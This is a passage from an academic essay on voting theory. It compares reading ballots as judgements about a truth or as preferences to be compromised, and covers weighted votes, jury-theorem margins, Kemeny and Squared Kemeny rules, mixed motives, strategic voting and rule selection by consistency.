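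There is also the practical objection that the weights depend on how often each voter is right, which we can't know without already knowing the answers the vote is meant to find.

But the group can learn how competent its members are from old questions whose answers are now known, as Young's bank does. The difficulty is how many old questions it needs. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, show that when competences are unknown, no single rule is best for every set of competences the voters might have. If the group uses each voter's past success rate as her competence, a voter who has answered three out of three questions correctly gets infinite weight.

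They avoid this by starting with a prior belief about each voter's competence. If every competence between 0 and 1 is equally likely under that prior, a voter with *k* right answers out of *m* gets a weight of log((1 + *k*)/(1 + *m* − *k*)), which is about 1.4 for three out of three. In simulations with five experts, these weights did better than weights based directly on past success rates. Weights using the log-odds of the raw success rate outperformed a cruder alternative, the success rate minus one half, only after about 60 past questions. A board that votes eight times a year would take more than seven years to collect that many.

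When the right answers never become known, members can assess one another. *Towards Group Learning (2022)* models each judge's estimate of an expert's competence as the probability that the two would agree if they voted independently. A judge who is right 60 per cent of the time would estimate a 90 per cent expert's competence at 58 per cent and a 60 per cent expert's at 52 per cent. Both estimates are too low, but they still give the stronger expert about four times the weaker one's weight, more than enough to produce the best decisions on Young's board. Shapley and Grofman report that, under reasonable assumptions, how often a voter agrees with the majority is a good guide to how much weight she should have.

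But agreement is misleading when voters depend on one another. The three board members who follow the newsletter are always in the majority, so this method would rate them as infallible and give the most weight to the votes that most need discounting. Whoever chooses the method also gains power over the result, which is a serious danger in a national election, where no assessor would be neutral. The practical objection doesn't rule out weighting votes in a committee with a long record on similar questions, but it is very strong for an electorate.

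### Equality as a moral claim or an admission of ignorance

If a vote is meant to find the truth, equal votes reflect our ignorance about who judges better. In Berend and Kontorovich's model, voters get equal weights when we have the same prior belief about each of them and no track record, and their weights diverge as we learn how reliable each one is. A voter whose competence we think is as likely to be below one half as above it gets zero weight, so equal votes are useful only if we expect voters to do better than chance. Neutrality between options reflects a lack of earlier evidence for any of them, and counting each ballot as a separate judgement is reasonable only while we have no sign that the voters share a source. A group that wants the truth should give up each kind of equal treatment when it learns enough to do better.

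On the preference-aggregation reading, anonymity is a moral claim. A's skill at predicting inflation doesn't make her interests more important than C's, and three people who read the same review still have three sets of interests. Neutrality is a claim about fairness between the supporters of different options, so a study that predicts a policy's effects may change how people vote, but it shouldn't change how many votes the policy needs.

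Young's two arguments therefore agree on equal votes only when a group has no usable evidence of important differences in its members' reliability. A group with such evidence may still keep equal votes on a factual question because it doesn't trust anyone to set the weights. Giving up some accuracy to prevent abuse may be sensible, but Kemeny's rule with equal votes then no longer gives the group's best estimate of the truth.

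## What narrow majorities, cycles and lasting minorities mean

When a group has good reason to count every ballot equally, Kemeny's rule gives the same result whether we read it as an estimate of the truth or as a fair compromise, but the result can mean different things. A cycle, or a minority that loses every time, may be a sign of error if the rule is estimating the truth, and of a real conflict if it is finding a compromise. Sometimes this difference is a reason to change the rule.

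### How much a majority proves

When independent voters choose between two answers that were equally likely beforehand, and each voter has the same probability *p* of being right, the odds that the majority is right are (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵐ, where *m* is its lead in votes, whatever its share of the vote. *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List 2004) compares a jury of 12 that votes 12 to 0 for conviction with a jury of 1,000 that votes 507 to 493. The larger jury's verdict is more reliable because its lead is 14 votes instead of 12. When *p* is 0.6, the odds are about 290 to 1 for the larger jury and 130 to 1 for the smaller.

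A vote of 51 to 49 is therefore weak evidence. When *p* is 0.6, a lead of two gives odds of only 2.25 to 1. But 51 per cent of a million voters is a lead of 20,000, which makes the majority almost certain to be right even if *p* is only 0.51. List concludes that a court seeking the truth shouldn't define a special majority as a proportion, such as ten jurors out of twelve. If the court wants to be 99 per cent sure of guilt and *p* is 0.6, it needs a lead of twelve votes, whether it has twelve jurors or a thousand.

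Many people would still trust the unanimous jury more, with good reason. If *p* were 0.6, about 600 of the thousand jurors should have voted for the right answer. A result of 507 is six standard deviations below that (a standard deviation is the usual size of chance variation, here about 15 votes). So the assumption that gives odds of 290 to 1 also implies that such a close vote would almost never happen. The vote among a million people refutes that assumption even more clearly, since 510,000 is more than 180 standard deviations below the expected 600,000.

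The vote is thus also evidence about the voters' competence. Romeijn and Atkinson, in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, start with a uniform prior over the values of *p* and update it on the vote. The verdict's reliability then depends on the size of the jury as well as the lead. If every value of *p* between one half and 1 is equally likely beforehand, the jury that voted 12 to 0 has a 99.99 per cent probability of being right, compared with only 67 per cent for the jury that voted 507 to 493. The probability is 58 per cent for a vote of 51 to 49, but close to 100 per cent when a million voters split in the same proportion.

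This calculation assumes that voters do better than chance, which we can't tell from the count alone. Goodin and Estlund (2004), in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, point out that if 60 per cent of a large, independent electorate supports a proposal, *p* must be close to either 0.6 or 0.4. In the first case the majority is almost certainly right, and in the second it is almost certainly wrong. They suggest that the size of the majority can help us decide between the two. Someone inclined to trust her fellow citizens would find it hard to believe that they are right only 30 per cent of the time, but not 49.9 per cent. So she has more reason to accept a 70–30 result than a 50.1–49.9 one.

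But a very large majority can also be a reason for suspicion. Goodin and Estlund imagine a vote on a racially charged issue that splits 90 to 10 in an electorate that is 90 per cent white and 10 per cent black. The voters may be 90 per cent accurate, or they may simply have voted by race. When 98 per cent of the US senators voting supported the Gulf of Tonkin resolution, the most likely explanation was that they had all relied on President Johnson's fabrications.

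List also shows that the lead can mislead us if voters recognise one answer more easily than the other. Suppose that jurors vote to convict a guilty defendant 80 per cent of the time but acquit an innocent one only 60 per cent of the time. We would then expect twelve jurors to cast 9.6 votes to convict if the defendant is guilty and 4.8 if she is innocent. A vote of seven to five for conviction is therefore evidence of innocence. If guilt and innocence were equally likely beforehand, innocence is now 1.9 times as likely as guilt.

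If the ballots express preferences, the share of the vote is what matters. When a town divides 51 to 49 over whether to turn an empty building into a library or a gym, almost as many people lose as win, whether the town has a hundred residents or a million. A group that wants the truth can respond to a close vote by asking more people, but a larger vote with the same split does nothing to resolve a conflict of interests. The town would do better to look for a third option or divide the building.

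### Cycles in a large electorate

The number of voters also affects how we should interpret a cycle. Suppose we multiply our thirteen-voter profile by 1,000, so that 6,000 people submit *abc*, 5,000 submit *bca* and 2,000 submit *cab*. Kemeny's rule still gives *abc*, and *c* still beats *a*, now by 7,000 to 6,000.

With thirteen voters, that majority could easily be an accident. If *abc* is the true ranking and *p* is 0.6, *c* gets more votes than *a* about 11 per cent of the time. With 13,000 voters, chance can't plausibly explain it. Even if everyone ordered *a* and *c* by tossing a coin, 7,000 votes for *c* would be almost nine standard deviations above an even split. If *abc* were correct and voters did better than chance, *c* should get fewer than half the votes, so the discrepancy would be larger still. The other five rankings fit even worse, because each goes against a larger majority.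 The result is still implausible if some pairs are easier to judge than others, as long as voters judge independently and do better than chance on every pair.

Young's likelihood argument doesn't reveal this. When *p* is 0.6, the 13,000 ballots are about 10³⁵² times as probable under *abc* as under *bca*, but the likelihood only compares the rankings with one another. The noise model doesn't fit these ballots, so all six rankings explain them badly, and *abc* is only the best of the six. A group that wants the truth must also test whether its noise model fits.

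One possible reason is that the voters copied one another. If each of thirteen newsletters has a thousand readers who follow its advice, there are only thirteen independent judgements, and the cycle may again be an accident.

The true comparisons may also form a cycle, as they can in Elkind and Shah's model. Suppose that one crime policy is better than another if it does better on at least two of cost, speed and safety. If the policies rank *abc* on cost, *bca* on speed and *cab* on safety, then *a* really is better than *b*, *b* is better than *c*, and *c* is better than *a*. A large and competent electorate would report this cycle. The group was wrong to look for a true ranking, because there isn't one, and it should decide how much each criterion matters before it votes again.

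On the preference-aggregation reading, the voters may simply want different things. The ranking *abc* is still the closest to their ballots, but 7,000 people can complain that it puts *a* above *c* against the majority's wishes. If the ballots were judgements, we could reasonably dismiss a majority of 7 to 6 as weak evidence, but not one of 7,000 to 6,000. If they are preferences, we have to tell the 7,000 that some majority must lose and that theirs is the smallest. This reply is equally good for any number of voters, but it doesn't suggest that the 7,000 are mistaken.

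### A minority that keeps losing

Suppose that a council of a hundred members votes on ten unrelated proposals, and the same forty lose by 60 to 40 each time. If the members were independent and each had a competence of 0.6, a particular member would have about a one in 9,500 chance of being wrong all ten times, and the losing side should change from vote to vote. So if the forty are making mistakes, their mistakes aren't independent.

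The forty may all rely on the same misleading source, but so may the sixty. If each bloc's votes reflect a single judgement, we learn little from their sizes about which is right. The forty may also want something different from the sixty, in which case they haven't made a mistake and may be owed a share of the decisions.

Suppose our five friends eat out five times, and each time three want pizza and two want Thai food. Majority rule gives them pizza every time, though many people would think it fairer to have Thai food twice. Suppose instead that five doctors vote 3 to 2 that one drug is better than another. Giving the second drug to two patients in every five, to represent the minority, would be wrong. If each doctor has a competence of 0.6 and neither drug was favoured beforehand, the first drug has a 60 per cent chance of being better. Each patient therefore has a 60 per cent chance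 of getting the better drug if everyone receives the first, but dividing the treatments lowers the average chance to 52 per cent.

A single vote on three or more options also allows compromise, because the collective ranking can agree with different voters on different pairs of options. In Young's example with 41 voters, Kemeny's two ways of averaging the ballots lead to different rankings.

| Ballot | Voters | Distance to *abc* | Distance to *bac* |
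|---|---|---|---|
| *abc* | 21 | 0 | 1 |
| *bca* | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| *cab* | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| *cba* | 11 | 3 | 2 |
| **Total distance** | | 51 | 60 |
| **Total squared distance** | | 135 | 106 |

Kemeny's rule, the median, gives *abc*, and the mean gives *bac*. Young finds the mean less credible, since 21 of the 41 voters rank *a* first and 25 of the 41 prefer *a* to *b*. He argues that squaring gives extreme ballots too much weight. The eleven *cba* voters help *b* overtake *a* because they disagree with most other voters about *c*, not because they care especially about *b*.

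Changing the result from *abc* to *bac* reduces a *cba* voter's squared distance from 9 to 4 and increases an *abc* voter's from 0 to 1. The *cba* voter's opinion about *a* and *b* therefore counts five times as much as the *abc* voter's. This is a serious objection if we think everyone should have an equal say on each pair.

But the complaint about extreme ballots is less convincing than it sounds. Statisticians distrust extreme observations because they are often errors. If the ballots are preferences, though, a *cba* voter loses most under *abc*, which reverses her whole ranking, and that might be a reason to give her more weight. The profile also looks more like two opposed camps than a group making errors about one true ranking. If *abc* were correct and *p* were 0.6, *acb* and *bac* would be the most common wrong ballots, and the chance that none of the 41 voters submitted either would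 be about one in 300 million.

### Proportional rankings

Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024), in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*, argue that Young and Levenglick dismissed the mean too quickly. In their example, a traveller wants a website to sort hotels by price, reviews and location, weighted 60, 30 and 10 per cent. Kemeny's rule returns the price ranking, because any ranking with more than half the weight determines the whole result. Lederer and colleagues think a criterion with 51 per cent of the weight should have 51 per cent of the influence, not all of it.

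The mean, called the Squared Kemeny rule, achieves this when the ballots contain only two different rankings. In the paper's example, the price and review rankings of six hotels disagree on ten pairs. With weights of 70 and 30 per cent, the rule follows price on seven of those pairs and reviews on three. If sixty members of our council submit *abc* and forty submit *cba*, the rule produces a tie between *acb* and *bac*. Each agrees with the majority on two pairs and with the minority on one.

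Lederer and colleagues prove that the Squared Kemeny rule is the only rule that satisfies neutrality, reinforcement, a mild continuity condition and proportionality for two rankings. Their theorem resembles Young and Levenglick's, but replaces the Condorcet property with proportionality. So someone who accepts neutrality and reinforcement still has to decide whether a majority should always determine the order of neighbouring options, or two camps should split the pairs they disagree about in proportion to their sizes. That choice depends on what the vote is for, so it can't be settled mathematically.

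Proponents of the Squared Kemeny rule grant that majority control is desirable in elections and when a group seeks a true ranking. They recommend the mean for combining criteria and for some votes, such as a hiring committee's ranking of applicants or a group of friends' list of restaurants. One of their tests ranks 25 cities, giving 40 per cent of the weight to income per head and 30 per cent each to clean air and sunshine. Kemeny's rule gives the same top five as income alone, including Zurich and Dublin, which are among the five least sunny cities. The Squared Kemeny rule replaces those two with Toronto and Dubai.

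The mean has a practical disadvantage when people vote strategically. Lederer and colleagues show that under the Squared Kemeny rule, a voter can sometimes misreport her ranking to get a result that lies between her true ranking and the result she would get by voting honestly. She can't do this under Kemeny's rule.

The Squared Kemeny rule also doesn't guarantee every minority a proportional share. With six options, it can produce the exact reverse of a ranking that has about 17 per cent of the weight. Lederer (2025), in *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation*, requires the result to agree with each ranking on at least that ranking's share of the pairs, rounded down. With seven options there are 21 pairs, so the result must agree on at least two pairs with a ranking that has 10 per cent of the weight. In one example, the Squared Kemeny result agrees with such a ranking on only one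 pair, and the Kemeny result on none.

Lederer's alternative, the Proportional Sequential Borda rule, meets this requirement. It puts the option with the highest Borda score first, removes it and repeats this with the remaining options. After each step, it reduces the weight of each input ranking in proportion to its contribution to the winning score. Voters who strongly influenced the top of the final ranking therefore have less influence on the rest.

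By Lederer's standard, *abc* is acceptable in Young's example. The eleven *cba* voters are 27 per cent of the electorate, which entitles them to 0.8 of a pair, or none after rounding down. The forty council members are entitled to 1.2 pairs, which rounds down to one, but *abc* gives them none. Counting pairs is a crude way to measure what people get, though. The ranking *acb* gives the forty their pair by putting *c* above *b*, but their least preferred option is still first, so they gain nothing if the council can afford only one project.

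### Advice for the outvoted

Rousseau told the outvoted citizen that the result proves her mistaken. Under the jury theorem's assumptions, he exaggerates only a little when the majority's lead is large. When *p* is 0.6 and the vote is 55 to 45, each voter on the losing side should put the odds that she is wrong at 58 to 1. In *The paradox of persisting opposition*, Goodin concludes that if voters treat one another's votes as evidence, even fairly small majorities should convince the minority, and opposition should disappear. He finds this jarring for democratic theory. Parties that lose elections go on opposing the winners, and it would be strange to call all of them irrational.

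Some outvoted people have good evidence of their own. Suppose a scientist's measurements favour her side by 1,000 to 1. If she loses by 55 to 45, the other 99 votes favour the majority by about 86 to 1, so she can still put the odds that she is right at almost 12 to 1. But this calculation treats her as much better informed than the other voters, so she has to consider whether they had equally good measurements.

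She might instead doubt that people do better than chance on the question. A 55 to 45 split in a large electorate is as consistent with a *p* of 0.45 as with a *p* of 0.55. If *p* is below 0.5, the majority's verdict is evidence for her own view, but she would need some reason other than having lost to think that most people are wrong and she is not.

Persisting opposition is easier to defend when the disagreement isn't only about facts. *Rationalizing Persisting Opposition* argues that a majority's view is evidence about shared facts but not about evaluations. Someone outvoted on prison sentences may therefore have reason to change her mind about what reduces crime, but not about how much punishment is just. Similarly, the friend who wanted Thai food has learned that most of the group wanted pizza, but this is no evidence that she would enjoy pizza more.

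Rousseau could reply that an outvoted citizen can still be wrong about the general will. But the other citizens' votes are evidence about the general will only if they were voting on that question too. If the sixty council members voted for whatever benefited themselves, the result gives the forty no reason to think that their own judgment of the common good was wrong. Rousseau allowed for this when he required the majority to have the qualities of the general will, but the vote count doesn't show whether it has them.

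An outvoted person who expects to win other votes may have reason to accept a defeat without changing her mind, because the same rule also works for her. The forty who lose every time don't have this reason. If their votes express preferences, that is a strong argument for giving them a share.

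## Whether ballots report judgements or preferences

In many votes, some ballots report judgements and others report preferences. Outvoted people need to know which the other ballots report before they can decide whether to change their minds or demand a share. Such a mixture raises a problem that the two pure cases don't, contrary to what Young assumes in arguing by cases.

### The mixed-motivation problem

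The philosopher Jonathan Wolff described the problem in *Democratic Voting and the Mixed-Motivation Problem* (1994). Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* (2024) gives his example, stated here for a hundred voters. Option A benefits 40 voters, and B benefits the other 60. In both groups, 80 per cent believe B is better for the common good and 20 per cent believe A is. The 40 vote for what benefits them, while the 60 vote for what they think is good for all. Option A gets 40 votes from the first group and 12 from the second, so it wins by 52 to 48.

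B would have won by 60 to 40 if everyone had voted from self-interest, and by 80 to 20 if everyone had voted for the common good as they saw it. The majority for A therefore reflects neither what most people want nor what most people think is right.

A larger electorate makes this worse. Suppose that B is better for the common good, and that each voter who considers the question has an 80 per cent chance of seeing this. In Wolff's mixture the average chance of a vote for B is then only 0.48, so a very large electorate would almost certainly choose A. If everyone considered the common good, the majority would instead become more reliable as the electorate grew. Self-interested voters can also do well as a group if each usually recognises her own interests and the aim is to find what benefits the majority. In *Information, Individual Errors, and Collective Performance*, Miller (1996) reviews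 a version of the jury theorem that allows for such conflicts of interest.

One could object that voters' mistakes cause the trouble, not their mixed motives. If all 60 had judged the common good correctly, B would have won. The same count could also arise if all 100 voted from self-interest and 12 of the 60 were wrong about what would benefit them.

The result in Wolff's example depends on voters making mistakes, but the mixture of motives affects how much harm those mistakes do. If everyone voted from self-interest and a fifth of each group made a mistake, B would still win by 56 to 44, because some of the people who would benefit from A would vote for B. In Wolff's example, mistakes can only take votes from B, because only the people who would benefit from B are considering the common good.

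The example also requires motives to follow interests very closely. If three of the 40 considered the common good instead, B would be slightly ahead on average. If half of each group voted from self-interest and half for the common good, B would win by 70 to 30. So mixed motives often do no harm, but no one can tell from the vote count alone when they have.

### Ten residents and three sites

If some voters rank three options by preference and others by judgement, their combined ballots can elect an option that few people favour on either basis. Suppose ten residents rank three sites for a health centre. Each has one ranking by how convenient the sites are for her and another by how well she thinks they would serve the town. The ballot asks only for "your ranking", so five residents report the first and the other five report the second.

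| Residents | What they want | What they judge best | What they report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | *acb* | *bac* | *acb* |
| 2 | *cab* | *bac* | *cab* |
| 3 | *abc* | *bca* | *bca* |
| 2 | *abc* | *cba* | *cba* |

Kemeny's rule and Borda's rule both put *a* first on the ballots of the five residents who report what they want, and *b* first on the ballots of the five who report a judgement. But when we pool the ten ballots, *c* beats each of the other sites by 7 to 3 and wins under both rules, although only two of the ten residents want *c* most and only two judge it best.

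Option *c* isn't a good compromise between convenience and the needs of the town either. If all ten residents reported both rankings, the twenty ballots would put *a* above *c* by 13 to 7, and *b* above *c* by the same margin. Option *c* wins the actual vote only because the ballots leave out half of the rankings, which happen to be the ones unfavourable to *c*.

A follower of Arrow could reply that all ten ballots express preferences, because his definition of preferences includes values as well as tastes. On this view there is no mixture, and Kemeny's rule finds a compromise between the rankings people submitted. But the compromise may be unfair to those who voted for the good of others. In Wolff's example, the interests of the 40 count twice, once in their own votes and again when the 60 consider what is good for everyone. The interests of the 60 count only as part of the common good.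 People would then have less influence because they were public-spirited, and anonymity doesn't prevent this, since each person still has one vote.

### When honest voting is not the best strategy

Even voters who all want the right answer may have reason not to report their own judgements. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) showed in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* that a voter can sometimes do better by not voting honestly when everyone else does, so honest voting by everyone need not be a Nash equilibrium.

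A vote matters only if it changes the result, and a voter can learn something from the others' votes being that close. Suppose five jurors decide by simple majority, guilt and innocence were equally likely beforehand, and both kinds of wrong verdict are equally bad. As in List's example, guilt is easier to recognise than innocence. Each juror's evidence points to guilt 80 per cent of the time if the defendant is guilty, and to innocence 60 per cent of the time if she is innocent.

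On a jury of five, a juror whose evidence points to guilt should think guilt twice as likely as innocence. But her vote decides the verdict only if the other four split two to two. If they vote honestly, that split is 2.25 times as probable when the defendant is innocent. Innocence is therefore slightly more likely than guilt when her vote matters, so she should vote to acquit even though her own evidence suggests guilt.

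The effect is much larger for Young's jury of twelve if conviction must be unanimous. A juror who thinks the defendant is innocent can then change the verdict only if the other eleven vote to convict. If each juror has a competence of 0.6 and the others vote honestly, the evidence in that case favours guilt by about 58 to 1, even counting her own doubts, so she should vote to convict. But if all twelve reasoned this way, they would convict regardless of the evidence.

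People who want different results have another motive to misreport. Kemeny's rule ranks our thirteen voters' options *abc*, so *a* wins. This is the worst result for the five *bca* voters if they care only about the winner. If they swap *b* and *c* on their ballots, *c* beats both *a* and *b* by 7 to 6. The five then get their second choice, and the six *abc* voters get their last choice instead of their first.

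These two problems have different remedies. The jurors have reason to misreport because the rule makes poor use of honest votes. Each juror cares only about the group's chance of being right, and she could not improve it by misreporting if the rule made the best possible use of honest votes. Simple majority does so under the jury theorem's assumptions, if both answers are equally easy to recognise and equally likely beforehand. The jurors could also tell one another what evidence they have. Neither remedy helps with the five *bca* voters, who gain by misreporting at the expense of the others. Discussion might even make misreporting easier for them, since they would learn how everyone else planned to vote.

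Voters may also care about the act of voting itself. Meya, Poutvaara and Schwager distinguish expressive voters from those who vote for their own financial gain and those who want to affect the result for the sake of others. *When Voters Like to Be Right* considers people who want their own vote to be correct as well as the group's decision, and gives the example of Hillary Clinton's vote for military intervention in Iraq, which she later regarded as a mistake.

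Expressive motives matter most in large groups. If 1,001 independent voters each have a competence of 0.6, the chance that a given voter will break an even split among the rest is about three in a hundred billion. A voter therefore gives up almost nothing by supporting the answer she would like to be associated with. Morgan and Várdy's *Mixed Motives and the Optimal Size of Voting Bodies* shows that even arbitrarily small expressive motives can significantly change how people vote. Large voting bodies in their model do no better than a coin toss unless those motives conflict very little with the goal of getting the right result.

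### How to find out what ballots report

Defining voting in a certain way doesn't settle whether ballots report judgements or preferences. *Voting and Democracy* (1995) separates the question of what voting is from the questions of what voters aim at and what they ought to aim at. Even if a philosopher concluded that a vote is by nature a statement about the common interest, we would still need to know what voters were aiming at before treating their ballots as evidence about the common interest.

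The organiser can start by asking a clearer question. The ten residents would probably have ranked the sites differently if the form had asked "Which site would serve the town best?" instead of just asking for a ranking. To test how much the wording matters, the organiser could give that question to a random half of a large electorate and ask the other half which site they would find most convenient. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the wording affected at least some voters. If they don't, voters may have ignored the question, or the site they want may also be the one they judge best. Clear wording can't stop a voter from claiming that the site nearest her home is best for everyone, and the instructions that AI developers give to people who compare outputs have the same limitation.

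Another approach is to give voters more information and see whether they agree. If the members of a central bank's board agree once they have seen the same inflation figures, their earlier disagreement was probably about facts. But preferences also depend on facts. Five friends may agree on pizza after learning that the Thai restaurant has a two-hour queue, though there is no correct choice of dinner. People may also converge because they want to fit in. If voters continue to disagree, that does not prove that their preferences conflict either, because the evidence may be weak, or some voters may have good reason to distrust it.

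We can also check whether votes follow people's interests or identities. If nearly all tenants support a rent law and nearly all landlords oppose it, self-interest is the obvious explanation. This test works best when it is clear who would gain or lose. Meya and colleagues point out that the costs and benefits of a large infrastructure project are more widespread and uncertain, so people may vote differently because they expect different effects or feel differently about risk.

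A strong link between votes and interests doesn't prove that voters are reporting preferences. Tenants may know things about renting that landlords don't, and people often sincerely believe that what helps them helps everyone. The test can also miss public spirit. In Wolff's example, all 40 members of one group and 12 of the 60 in the other vote for A. We would see the same pattern if everyone were selfish and the 12 had misjudged their own interests. The absence of a link doesn't show that voters are making judgements either, since tastes in food may have nothing to do with income or ethnicity.

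Finally, we can test whether a noise model fits the ballots. A cycle in a large electorate or a minority that keeps losing is evidence against independent judgements about a common truth, but it doesn't show that the voters want different things, because they may have copied one another. A good fit proves even less, because if a thousand diners happened to rank three restaurants in the proportions that Condorcet's model predicts, the model would fit perfectly even though no ranking was correct.

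The tests are more informative together. Suppose that residents of a town each vote for the site nearest to them, and still do so after reading a study of travel times that they all accept. This would be hard to explain as an honest mistake about which site serves the town best. If most of them instead changed their votes to match the study, wherever they lived, their earlier ballots were probably judgements.

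### Leaving the choice to the organiser or the data

On RoboVote, a website for group decisions that Benadè, Kahng and Procaccia discussed in 2017, the organiser of a poll chooses whether it concerns objective opinions or subjective preferences. For objective opinions, the site assumes that the ballots are fairly accurate on average and looks for the result whose largest possible error is smallest. For subjective preferences, it assumes that each voter would get some unknown amount of satisfaction from each option, and looks for the result that would fall least short of the greatest possible total satisfaction in the worst case. Pitis and Zhang similarly distinguish "collective estimation" from "collective compromise".

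RoboVote thus requires the decision that Young hoped groups could avoid, but this allows each rule to suit its purpose. Neither setting suits the ten residents, whose ballots are half judgements and half preferences. The organiser may also be wrong about whether voters are reporting judgements or preferences, or may choose the setting that helps her favourite option. To prevent this, a group could require her to choose before anyone votes and to tell the voters which question they are answering.

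Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, propose Aggregation by Consistency, a method that uses the ballots to choose a voting rule without assuming that there is a correct answer. The method starts with a list of acceptable rules. It divides the voters at random into two groups, applies each rule to each group, and counts the pairs of options that the two results order differently. It selects the rule with the least disagreement on average over the possible divisions. In practice, a computer estimates this average from a sample of divisions.

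The method has to penalize or exclude rules that are consistent only because they ignore the ballots. Berker and colleagues count a tied pair as half a disagreement, so a rule that always declares a tie doesn't count as perfectly consistent. A rule that always returns the same ranking would be perfectly consistent, but they exclude it because they allow only neutral and anonymous rules, and it isn't neutral.

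They have good reasons to value consistency. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two panels review the same papers, and the panels disagreed about more than half of the accepted ones. Authors could fairly complain that acceptance depended on which panel they got. The method also does well when there is a correct answer to find. In experiments with ballots generated from known noise models, it selected the maximum-likelihood estimator whenever possible.

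However, a rule can give consistent results that are wrong. If many voters follow the same misleading newsletter, a random division puts some of them in each group, and both groups make the same mistake. So the method can reduce the effect of chance on an estimate, but it can't detect an error that voters share.

If ballots report preferences, consistency can conflict with fairness. Suppose again that sixty members of a council submit *abc* and forty submit *cba*. Kemeny's rule gives *abc* in both halves in about 94 per cent of random divisions. The Squared Kemeny rule, which gives the forty some influence on the result, produces a tie between *acb* and *bac*. If the council breaks the tie by lot, the two halves will get different rankings about half the time. The method would then favour Kemeny's rule, which gives the minority no influence. Consistency matters less when everyone affected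 has voted than when the voters are a small sample of those affected, because a different sample might have produced a different result.

The method also doesn't distinguish judgements from preferences, so it would select the same rule for a thousand experts and a thousand diners who submitted identical rankings. A better rule wouldn't fix the ten residents' vote either, because their ballots omit half of the relevant rankings. The residents would have to answer the two questions separately and then decide how much their own convenience should count against the good of the town.

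## When the truth to be estimated is what people prefer

Suppose the ten residents had all been asked only which site they would find most convenient. No site would be the correct answer, but there would still be facts about what each resident wants and which site Kemeny's rule would choose from everyone's true rankings. A survey could get that choice wrong. This suggests a way to reconcile the two readings. The group can use a fairness argument to decide which rule should apply to people's real preferences. When it can observe those preferences only imperfectly, it can use statistics to estimate what the rule would choose from them.

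### Target, data and estimator

The target is the result the chosen rule would give if applied to everyone's real preferences. The data are whatever the group can observe, such as a sample of ballots, predictions of how people would vote, or careless answers. The estimator is the procedure that turns the data into a guess at the target.

Suppose a large city divides over three options in the same proportions as our thirteen voters, and its council has decided that Kemeny's rule is the fairest compromise. The target is then *abc*, the ranking the rule would give if every resident voted. If the council polls residents at random and applies the rule to their ballots, it gets *abc* about 78 per cent of the time with 100 residents and more than 99 per cent of the time with 1,000. A result of *bca* would be a mistaken estimate of the city's compromise ranking, even if the options are restaurants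 and no ranking of them is correct in itself.

The majorities in this city form a cycle. In a large electorate, a cycle was strong evidence against Condorcet's noise model, but it causes no difficulty here, because each resident has her own true ranking and the council doesn't assume a common one behind all the ballots.

Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, studies this kind of estimation when there are too many people and issues to ask everyone about everything. The data are randomly drawn pairs of a person and an issue. For yes-or-no issues, the target is the set of decisions that agrees with the population's views as often as possible, with more important issues given more weight. Qiu proves that the decisions that agree best with the sample come close to this target if the sample is large enough. The sample has to be larger when more combinations of decisions are possible, because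 it is then easier to find a combination that fits the sample by chance. Qiu's examples include juries, legislatures and the data that developers use to train AI systems. Collecting more data makes the estimate more accurate but doesn't establish that the target is fair.

Separating the target from the estimator also means that treating people equally can require weighting their ballots unequally. Suppose a city has 9,000 homeowners and 1,000 tenants, and a survey reaches 100 of each. Each homeowner's ballot then represents 90 people and each tenant's represents 10, so the council should count each homeowner's ballot nine times as heavily as each tenant's.

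Careless answers can even make the less popular option get more votes. Suppose 100,000 residents are choosing between a library and a gym. Half of them answer carefully and report their real preference 90 per cent of the time. The other half answer carelessly and report it 60 per cent of the time. Among the careful residents, 60 per cent want the library, and among the careless ones, 65 per cent want the gym. In total, 52,500 people want the gym. But on average the forms will show 52,500 votes for the library, because the careless residents' mistakes cancel out most of their lead for the gym.

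If each person reports correctly with probability *p*, a group's lead shrinks by a factor of 2*p* − 1, so we can recover it by dividing by that number. This gives each careful answer a weight of 1.25 and each careless one 5. When the ballots were judgements about interest rates, the best rule instead gave less weight to the less reliable members. We can ignore an unreliable forecaster because others are forecasting the same thing, but we can't learn what the careless residents want from anyone else's ballot.

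The correction also magnifies chance errors. In this city, the gym's corrected lead would average 5,000, with a standard deviation of about 1,100, which is accurate enough. In a town of 1,000 people, the lead would average 50, with a standard deviation of about 110, so the town would do better to ask again more carefully.

### Total welfare as the fact to be found

The target can be something other than the result of a voting rule. Utilitarians, following Jeremy Bentham, want the option that gives people the greatest total welfare. Ballots don't record how much each voter would gain or lose, so utilitarians have to treat total welfare as an unknown fact and ask how well a vote can estimate it.

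*Condorcet meets Bentham* (Pivato, 2015) gives a condition under which majorities always favour the option with more total welfare. For any two options, each voter has a difference in welfare between the first and the second. A majority prefers the first option if the median difference is positive, and the first option gives more total welfare if the mean difference is positive. Pivato calls a profile "reasonable" if the median and the mean have the same sign for every pair of options. Majority preferences then match the ranking by total welfare, so they can't form a cycle, and the Condorcet winner has the highest total. Kemeny's rule also gives this ranking, because it follows the majorities whenever they form one.

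The five friends show how the condition can fail. If three of them would enjoy pizza more by one unit each, and the other two would enjoy Thai food more by four units each, pizza comes out ahead on the median and Thai food on the mean. Our thirteen voters must fail the condition too. Their three majorities form a cycle, but a ranking by total welfare can't, so at least one majority prefers an option with no more total welfare than the alternative, though the ballots don't show which.

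Pivato argues that large populations will often meet the condition. Suppose that each voter's welfare from the options is drawn independently from the same probability distribution, and that for every pair of options the mean and median differences in welfare have the same sign. The chance that the profile is reasonable then approaches 1 as the population grows. Pivato gives an example with seven options and 10,000 voters. For every pair, a randomly chosen voter has at least a 60 per cent chance of preferring the option that is better on average, and the standard deviation of the welfare differences is at most about three times their mean. The profile then has at least a 97.5 per cent chance of being reasonable.

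That 60 per cent plays the same role as competence in the jury theorem, although no voter needs an opinion about total welfare. Each votes for what she wants, and the winning option is the one that is best for everyone taken together. Pivato notes the resemblance, but adds that the jury theorem concerns an objective factual question, while his own result concerns social welfare.

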